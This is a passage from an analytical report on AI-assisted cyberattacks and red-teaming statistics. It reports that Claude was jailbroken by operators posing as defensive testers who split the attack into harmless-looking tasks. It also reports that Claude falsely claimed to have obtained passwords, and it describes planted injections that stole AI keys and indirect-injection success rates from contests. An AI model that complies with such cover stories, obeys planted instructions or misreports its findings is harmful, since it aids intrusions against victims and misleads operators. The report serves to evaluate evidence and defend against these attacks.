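The operators posed as defensive testers and split the attack into requests that each looked like routine technical work. Anthropic's two accounts differ slightly on the false identity. In the full report, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies, while in the shorter post they told Claude that it worked for one.

A professional tester runs many of the same scans as a thief, but with the consent of the systems' owner, which the model can't verify from the conversation. A claim of authorised testing doesn't always work, however, and in the Nx attack it led to refusals. So splitting up the work may have mattered more than the cover story, or the operators may have told it more convincingly. Researchers could compare the two methods if Anthropic published some of the prompts.

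Anthropic writes that Claude carried out its tasks without access to the wider malicious context. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of its explanation, in which Claude also kept track of operations over several days, created a hidden account on a victim's system and ranked stolen data by intelligence value. A tester might create such an account to show that it was possible, but would have little reason to rank a client's secrets that way. Perhaps only the operators' software held the full context and each instance of Claude saw a fragment. Prompts from the fifth phase would show how much Claude had been told by then.

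### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of it. Anthropic has described this figure in several ways. Two come from Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. His sworn testimony to Congress on 17 December 2025 appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

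| Source | Claude's 80 to 90 percent is a share of |
|---|---|
| Full report | "Tactical operations" or "tactical work" |
| Shorter post | The campaign |
| Graham's spoken testimony | The work that previously required humans |
| Graham's written testimony | The campaign's tasks |

The written testimony, the clearest account, attributes the remaining 10 to 20 percent to tasks in which people reviewed Claude's results and directed it. But a scan of 1,000 addresses could count as one task or as 1,000. According to the full report, Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. If requests counted heavily, failed attempts and false leads would have increased Claude's share.

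The figure probably isn't a share of working time, because Claude accounts for between 86 and 99 percent of the combined hours in Anthropic's two examples, mostly above the claimed range. It isn't a success rate either, since most of the intrusions failed.

Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. If the operator counts as an eleventh worker, Claude's share would be about 91 percent, close to the top of the range. But the estimate does not independently support the range, because he offered the percentage to illustrate what he meant by the team.

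All these versions seem to leave out the work of building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said it was "human intensive", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Suppose Claude did a share $s$ of the work during the campaign, and people had first spent $f$ times the campaign's total work on building the software. Claude's share of the whole project would then be

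$$s' = \frac{s}{1+f}.$$

If $s$ is 85 percent and building the software took half as much work as the campaign, Claude's share falls to 57 percent. Half is an illustrative figure, because Anthropic doesn't say how much work the software took. The operators could also reuse the software, so $f$ would shrink with every new target.

Anthropic treats the speed of the operation as proof that Claude acted autonomously. In its shorter post, the company first claimed "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even at the lower rate, nobody was typing each request by hand, but a simple script that sends prepared prompts can be just as fast, so the speed doesn't show that Claude chose the next step.

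In The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack targeting 30 organizations*, Klein said the attacks ran with essentially the click of a button and little human interaction afterwards. But he told CyberScoop that Claude waited for a human review before moving from mapping a target to testing it, and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Both descriptions can be true if the click started a stage that ended in a review. The second is more useful because it identifies points where the operation would have stopped without a person.

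### Claude's false claims of success

Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings during the espionage campaign and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords, but they didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which slowed them down.

Investigators have the same problem. A note in which Claude says it entered a network can't prove the intrusion, because the note may be another false claim. Data returned by the victim's server would be much better evidence, and the victim's own records would be better still. Anthropic says it validated the handful of successful intrusions but doesn't explain how. Its August account of the extortion campaign doesn't mention false claims, although the criminal also used Claude Code. It would help to know whether Anthropic checked each of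 the 17 organisations separately or relied partly on Claude's summaries.

Reporters also made mistakes about the outcome. CyberScoop opens its article by saying Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations, when 30 was the approximate number of targets. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* makes the opposite mistake by reporting that the attack was ultimately prevented. A case record should list about 30 attempts and a handful of intrusions, with Anthropic as the source for both.

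### Whose permission was missing

In both campaigns, the user wanted everything the agent did. But the attacks lacked permission from Anthropic, whose usage policy forbids them, and from the organisations that owned the systems. Both campaigns also pass the language test, because the operators used false stories to get past Claude's training.

The attackers ran the software that carried out Claude's requests, so they could remove any limit or approval setting in it. Only Claude's training, Anthropic's monitoring of its service and the victims' own defences were left to stop the agent.

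The training didn't prevent either campaign, but the monitoring eventually caught the espionage group. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic detected the group within two weeks of its first confirmed offensive activity and banned the accounts over the following ten days. Some accounts may therefore have remained usable for more than three weeks.

Anthropic responded to both campaigns by banning accounts, improving its automatic detectors and sharing technical details with partners. After the espionage campaign, it also began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Outsiders can't easily test these measures. They could send Claude a similar cover story, but a refusal would be little evidence that Anthropic's detectors would now detect a real campaign sooner.

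### The missing technical evidence

Many security researchers objected to the November report because it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools already detect the techniques it describes. A specialist who goes by djnn complained that little of the information could be verified, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

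Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to release them publicly. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing can protect those partners, and it avoids telling the attackers exactly what Anthropic knows. But the complaint was fair, because a chemical company that hadn't received the indicators couldn't check whether the group had attacked it, and independent researchers couldn't test Anthropic's account.

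Published indicators would have settled only part of the dispute. They could have helped a victim confirm an intrusion, but a network address doesn't show whether a model or a person chose the next step. A well-documented case would need evidence of both the attack and the model's part in it. The Stack compares Anthropic's report with one from October 2025 by the security company Volexity, which did publish indicators for a group it calls UTA0388. Volexity had high confidence that the group used language models, but it had to infer this from the group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic could see what Claude did but published nothing that let outsiders confirm the attacks.

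### How much the model added

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Heise online quoted him asking why the models gave attackers "90% of what they want" while other users had to deal with obstruction and hallucinations. This partly misreads the figure, because a model can do 90 percent of the work and still fail against most of its targets. By Anthropic's account, the attackers also encountered plenty of hallucinations.

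Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Ordinary scanners also do nearly all the work of a scan without human help, so a high level of automation does not by itself make an attack new. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some independent researchers see little improvement over decades-old hacking tools.

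Graham conceded in his testimony that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques, but claimed a gain in speed and scale. Measuring that gain would require comparing the campaign with a similar one in which the same operators used the same tools without Claude. Anthropic's report includes no such comparison, so its estimate of a ten-person team is an informed opinion.

The company also goes beyond its evidence when it writes that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". It acknowledges in the same sentence that it can see only how people use Claude.

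### Commercial and political interests

Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models, so LeCun had an interest in the matter too.

Anthropic's account is more credible where it reflects badly on the company. Its admission that spies got past its safeguards and used its product to break into companies and government agencies was embarrassing, so it deserves considerable weight. The claim that Claude did the work of ten people is less embarrassing, because it also advertises what Claude can do. Anthropic ends its report by advising security teams to use AI for defence, which is reasonable advice but also helps it sell its product.

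An earlier episode is another reason to check Anthropic's claims about what its models can do. According to The Stack, Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, wrote in a 2024 post that one of its models could find complex vulnerabilities in source code. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug in Clinton's example and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a general audience.

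Anthropic also has a political interest in who was responsible. Graham used the campaign to argue that the United States should restrict China's access to advanced chips. As evidence of Chinese sponsorship, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security, office hours from nine to six, weekends off and a pause during a Chinese holiday. The office hours are weak evidence because attackers can fake them. The overlaps would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published them. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

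Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American service whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. That is possible, but they may have found Claude the most useful tool and accepted the risk of losing some accounts.

### What would count as corroboration

Many official and technical documents now mention the campaign, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) described it in a letter asking Anthropic to testify, but prefaced the description with "According to Anthropic's November 2025 report". MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* goes further than the company's account. Its summary describes Claude Code performing the whole sequence, from reconnaissance to exfiltration, at approximately 30 entities, although most of the attempts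 failed.

Graham's testimony is somewhat better evidence than a blog post, because a witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution. But he works for Anthropic and was describing its own investigation, so he can't independently confirm the findings.

None of these accounts includes corroboration from a victim, an authority that had examined a victim's systems, or a partner that had found the indicators in its own records. Anthropic could let outside reviewers examine its logs and report how often people stepped in. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows that outsiders can study the behaviour of an AI company's agents without the company publishing everything.

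Both campaigns clearly reach step 3 of the evidence scale, an attempt in the wild. For step 4, readers have to trust Anthropic's claim that the intrusions succeeded. A cautious reviewer would record both as "step 3, with step 4 reported by Anthropic" and change the grade if a victim came forward.

### The misuse report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five groups that used Claude for hacking on a large scale:

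| Group | Operators | Reported targets and effects |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies, whom Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations targeted, and over 300,000 identity records stolen from a North African authority |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Data of about 200 organisations stolen through one software provider, among other thefts |
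| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, including two students | About 50 organisations targeted, and student data stolen from an education company |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 26 gigabytes stolen from one victim, and roughly 30 AI companies attacked in about four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations targeted, with access gained to at least 14 |

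Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical, so they can't show how common such attacks are. They make what puzzled Saade less surprising, since other spies apparently used Claude too, but that evidence also comes from Anthropic. The company now calls the 2025 espionage campaign "suspected state-sponsored", though it had earlier expressed high confidence that a state was behind it. It doesn't explain the change, which may only be one of wording.

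The new report addresses some of the earlier criticism by including indicators for several groups, such as network addresses and domain names, that other organisations can search for in their own records. In one case, GTG-20006 broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers to infect their devices. According to Anthropic, Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's report can help confirm that somebody attacked hotel guests this way, but the evidence of Claude's part in the attacks still comes from Anthropic's records.

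Anthropic gives more detail about what Claude did in these operations than about how the operators got it to comply, so the language test is harder to apply here than in the 2025 campaigns, where both cover stories are known. An operator who deceived Claude clearly jailbroke it, but the case is less clear if Claude failed to recognise a plain request as part of a crime.

GTG-50020 is the clearest exception, because the attacker manipulated somebody else's AI system. The attacker planted instructions in an AI company's automated test environment, which then exposed the credentials it held, including keys to several providers' AI models. The attacker used the stolen keys in further attacks, but every attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model failed.

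This resembles the attack on Cline. Anthropic could probably see the stolen keys being used on its own service, which would be good evidence of the theft. The company that lost the keys would be the best witness to how they leaked, but Anthropic doesn't name it. Until that company or another witness confirms the planted instructions, this case should have the same cautious grade as the 2025 campaigns.

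Anthropic also warns against judging these operations by how autonomous they were. In several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a person directed every step. The share of the work Claude did, which was the main point of argument in November 2025, is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The number of victims and the kind of data they lost are better guides.

Stolen keys also make case records harder to fill in, because an attacker's prompts appear under the name of the customer whose key was stolen. The activist in GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed his requests with the owners' normal traffic. An investigator who finds attack instructions in a company's account should leave the "speaker" entry open until the company's own records show who was using the key.

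## Estimating how often agents give way

Outsiders can't calculate a success rate from most documented cases, including the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, because they usually don't know how many attempts failed. Freysa's 482 messages are an exception, but they concern one agent with one rule. Red-teaming contests, in which organisers invite people to attack test agents, provide much broader evidence because the organisers record every attempt.

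### The 2025 agent red-teaming challenge

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, held the largest of these contests from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 language models, and that over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

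The agents worked in 44 simulated scenarios, each with its own rules and a goal for the participant attacking the agent. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the participant had to make it disclose somebody else's records. In another, the participant planted text in a local events listing to make a calendar agent delete all of its user's appointments for 2025.

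The contest defined a violation more broadly than the three tests for a case do. Some scenarios only required forbidden text, such as copyrighted lyrics. *Agent Red-Teaming* mentions one in which the violation was going off topic to discuss cereal as soup. The tools were also simulated, so even a forbidden purchase had no real effect. The whole contest therefore belongs at step 1 of the evidence scale.

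Programs checked the agents' tool calls, and three language models voted on anything that required judgement. Participants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI. Some false successes still got through. One agent was forbidden to speak French, and a participant passed the automatic check by having it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. For an attack on another agent to count, the agent had to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but a participant convinced it that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual. The contest's rules excluded that trick, although using a false story to get an agent past a price cap is a jailbreak in the broad sense. The paper doesn't estimate how many such errors are in the total of 62,000.

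### What the average hides

Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives an average success rate of about 3.4 percent. Croft gives a range from 1.47 percent (about one attempt in 68) for the most resistant model to 6.49 percent (about one in 15) for the least resistant. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation at least once.

The method of attack mattered more than the model. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, direct attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time and indirect injections 27.1 percent. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. One of the most successful participants nevertheless told Croft that indirect injection was much harder. Its success rate could still be higher if mostly skilled people attempted it.

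The same comparison gives an overall rate of 12.7 percent, not 3.4 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A follow-up contest suggests a possible reason. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that participants could try an attack freely and ask for a judgement only when the result looked promising. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all 271,588 attempts, but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submitted for judging. If the 2025 figures for direct and indirect attacks also leave out unsubmitted attempts, readers can compare them with each other but not with the 3.4 percent.

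An average also mixes experts with beginners. In the follow-up contest, 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. A company attacked by one of those 50 should expect worse odds than the average.

Agents give way even more often when someone copies an attack that has already worked. After the 2025 contest, the researchers collected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single attack per scenario caused violations in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100 percent for most models.

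Attacks that beat a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. Dziemian and colleagues found that 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest, worked against the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The same message can therefore compromise agents at companies that use different models.

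### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and no attempt affects another, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At 3.4 percent per attempt, an attacker has a 29 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 97 percent chance within 100. Even a chance of 1 in 482 adds up over 482 attempts:

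$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{482}\right)^{482} \approx 0.63.$$

The result is 63 percent rather than 100 because some series of 482 attempts would contain several successes and others none. Estimating the chance per message from a single series is much less precise. If the messages were independent, one success after 481 failures would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 130 for that chance.

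### Why real attempts are not independent

People learn from their failures. The same participant told Croft that he spent several hours rewording one approach to a resistant model without success. He then tried a different idea and succeeded in ten minutes. In public contests such as Freysa, players can also learn from each other's failures.

A more general formula allows for this. If $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success is

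$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise that chance by another 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one success in 40 attempts is then 56 percent, compared with 4 percent without learning.

But repeated failure can also be a sign that the agent resists this kind of attack, so the next attempt is less likely to work. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. The simple formula gives 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100.

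This happened in a test of Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 computer tasks. Overall, 0.54 percent of attempts succeeded. From that average, the simple formula predicts at least one success in about nine of the tasks. But all 15 or so successes came from a single task, where the attacker succeeded in about 7.5 percent of attempts, and it never succeeded on the other 13.

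Successful attacks may also depend on each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with unfamiliar attacks on 40 difficult tasks. In the worst result for each version, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other in 11. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. The test is small, but it gives reason to doubt a vendor who cites thousands of blocked attacks without saying how many different kinds there were.

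### Success rates for 2026 models

Anthropic published the Opus 5 results in July 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its tests. The card also covers a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that were chosen from a later Gray Swan contest because they worked on several models. Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's main results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

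| Source of the result | Model | Added safeguards | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | None | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 5.5% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | Possibly some | 16.5% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Possibly some | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 2.3% |
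| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Not stated | 64.7% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Not stated | 94.3% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include filters, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude. But Anthropic also chooses which of its own tests to publish. The tracker provides a partial check. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Claude models came close behind the two best Gemini models.

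Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it has business ties to the companies it ranks, since AI developers sponsor its contests and Anthropic uses its attack software. It developed 12 of its new tests with Nvidia, whose model came last, so that partnership at least doesn't seem to have led to favorable treatment.

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can invent new ones. Anthropic therefore also tested its models against attackers who refine their methods. The next table gives results with extended reasoning switched on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

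| Setting | Model | No added safeguards: attempts, scenarios broken | With safeguards: attempts, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
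| Web browsing, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

In coding and computer use, the safeguard was a detector that inspects outside text before the model acts on it. In web browsing, Anthropic added a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls. The coding results may make Opus 5 look somewhat more resistant than it is, because Anthropic trained the attacker used in those tests against earlier models.

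The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the last row. A perfect score in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent in similar scenarios, and it doesn't show how the agent would handle a new kind of attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic safety check. The check let through no attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each, but Johann Rehberger's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

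### Comparing 2026 with 2025

The two contest averages, 3.4 percent in spring 2025 and 3.2 percent in the follow-up, are not directly comparable. The follow-up allowed only indirect injections, and in most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to conceal the attack. The models, scenarios and participants differed too. The success rate may have stayed nearly the same under these tighter rules because the agents had become more vulnerable, the attackers had improved, or the new scenarios were easier in other ways.

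Results from the same test are better evidence. Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark built from the 2025 contest because its models had scored at or near perfect for several releases. In 2025, ten of those attacks were enough to cause violations in nearly every scenario for most models. Progress continued in 2026. VentureBeat reports that in February an attacker with 200 attempts broke 78.6 percent of the computer-use scenarios against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards. The share was 50 percent for Opus 4.8 and 7 percent for Opus 5.

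The most resistant models have improved a great deal against known attacks, and probably somewhat against new ones. Part of the gain may come from familiarity, since Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their models. Some open models that companies can run themselves, however, still give way to most attackers within 15 attempts. Other developers publish less, which makes their progress harder to judge. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no comparable figures for repeated attacks.

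All these rates were measured under test conditions. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers read the conversation and know exactly which tool call to aim for, and asked vendors to switch off their filters. They call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer contest against production agents, the complete systems that companies offer to customers. The results of that contest should be closer to ordinary use.

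### Why incident counts are not rates

It may seem simpler to count published incidents and watch whether the number rises. But the number of recorded incidents, $R$, depends on at least four things:

$$R = A \times s \times d \times r,$$

where $A$ is the number of attempts, $s$ the share that succeed, $d$ the share of successes that someone detects and $r$ the share of those that become public. If attempts rise tenfold while the success rate falls to a fifth, recorded incidents double even though agents have become five times as hard to fool.

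The last two shares vary widely between kinds of case. Researchers and contest organisers detect almost all of their own successes and have good reason to publish them, which is why demonstrations are so common among the documented cases. Victims may notice nothing, because the agent's final answer can look harmless, as it did in thousands of successful attacks in the follow-up contest. A company that does notice an improper refund has little reason to announce it.

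Failed attacks are even harder to count, because the AI Incident Database leaves out most attacks that an agent's safeguards stopped. Even in the well-studied Nx attack, a missing file list didn't always mean that the agent had refused.

Adding up several databases doesn't solve the problem, because they overlap and define incidents differently. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap to estimate the total number of cases, including those missing from every list. If one database had 30 incidents, another had 20 and they shared 15, the usual estimate would be 30 × 20 / 15, or 40. This assumes that the lists were compiled independently. Incident databases draw on much of the same news coverage, so they share more cases than independent lists would and miss the same unreported attacks, which makes the estimate too low.

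A company can measure how often its agent gives way if it keeps the agent's logs and checks how much of the text the agent read was hostile. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside messages a day, one message in 10,000 is hostile, and the agent obeys 0.2 percent of the hostile ones. It would give way about once in 14 years, so its owner might reasonably consider it safe. Across 100,000 such agents, attackers would succeed about 7,300 times a year, and a public database would contain only the few successes that people noticed and reported.
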